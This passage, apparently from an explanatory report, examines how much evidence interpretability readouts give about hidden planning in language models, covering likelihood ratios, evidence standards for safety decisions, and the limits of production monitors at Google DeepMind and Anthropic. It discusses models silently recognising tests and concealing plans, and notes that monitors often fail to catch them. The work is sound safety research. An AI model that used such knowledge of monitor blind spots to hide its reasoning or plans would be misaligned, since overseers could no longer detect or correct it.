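| Only where the rhyme appeared | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.60 |
| Independently with planning, but only where the rhyme appeared without it | 48% | 10% | 4.8 | 0.55 |

In the second row, the readout adds no evidence beyond the swap. In the third, it weakens the case for planning, because among successful swaps the rhyme appears more often without planning than with it. Researchers who run both tests on the same prompts can count how often the two results occur together, so they don't have to assume independence.

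### Standards for different uses

A likelihood ratio of 2 may be enough for choosing the next experiment, if that experiment takes little effort. Nanda considers the Jacobian lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them, and wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. If the lens output during a test suggested that the model had silently recognised the test, Nanda would raise the probability of that "by a moderate amount".

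A published claim about a process needs much more evidence, because other researchers will build on it. The claim should pass every step of the procedure, and the paper should state which rival explanations remain. Even the probability of 0.75 in the invented study leaves one chance in four that the model didn't plan. Nanda also points out that the lens finds the variables a model stores but usually reveals little about how the model computes them, so a claim about the computation needs evidence from another source.

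The standard of evidence for a safety decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, a delay is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. A weak readout could be enough to raise the probability above that threshold.

Showing that a model has no hidden plan is harder than showing that it has one. Suppose a lens detects a hidden plan 60 per cent of the time when there is one, gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there isn't, and the prior probability of such a plan is 10 per cent. A readout that shows no plan lowers the probability only to about 4.5 per cent. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes a similar judgement from Nanda, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

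Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose researchers appear most often in this debate, have both moved towards practical tests of such tools. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress empirically. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. More of the models' reasoning now happens without appearing in their written output, and investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text in its production monitors, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

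Operators don't need to know which process a monitor detects, provided they know how often it is wrong. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".
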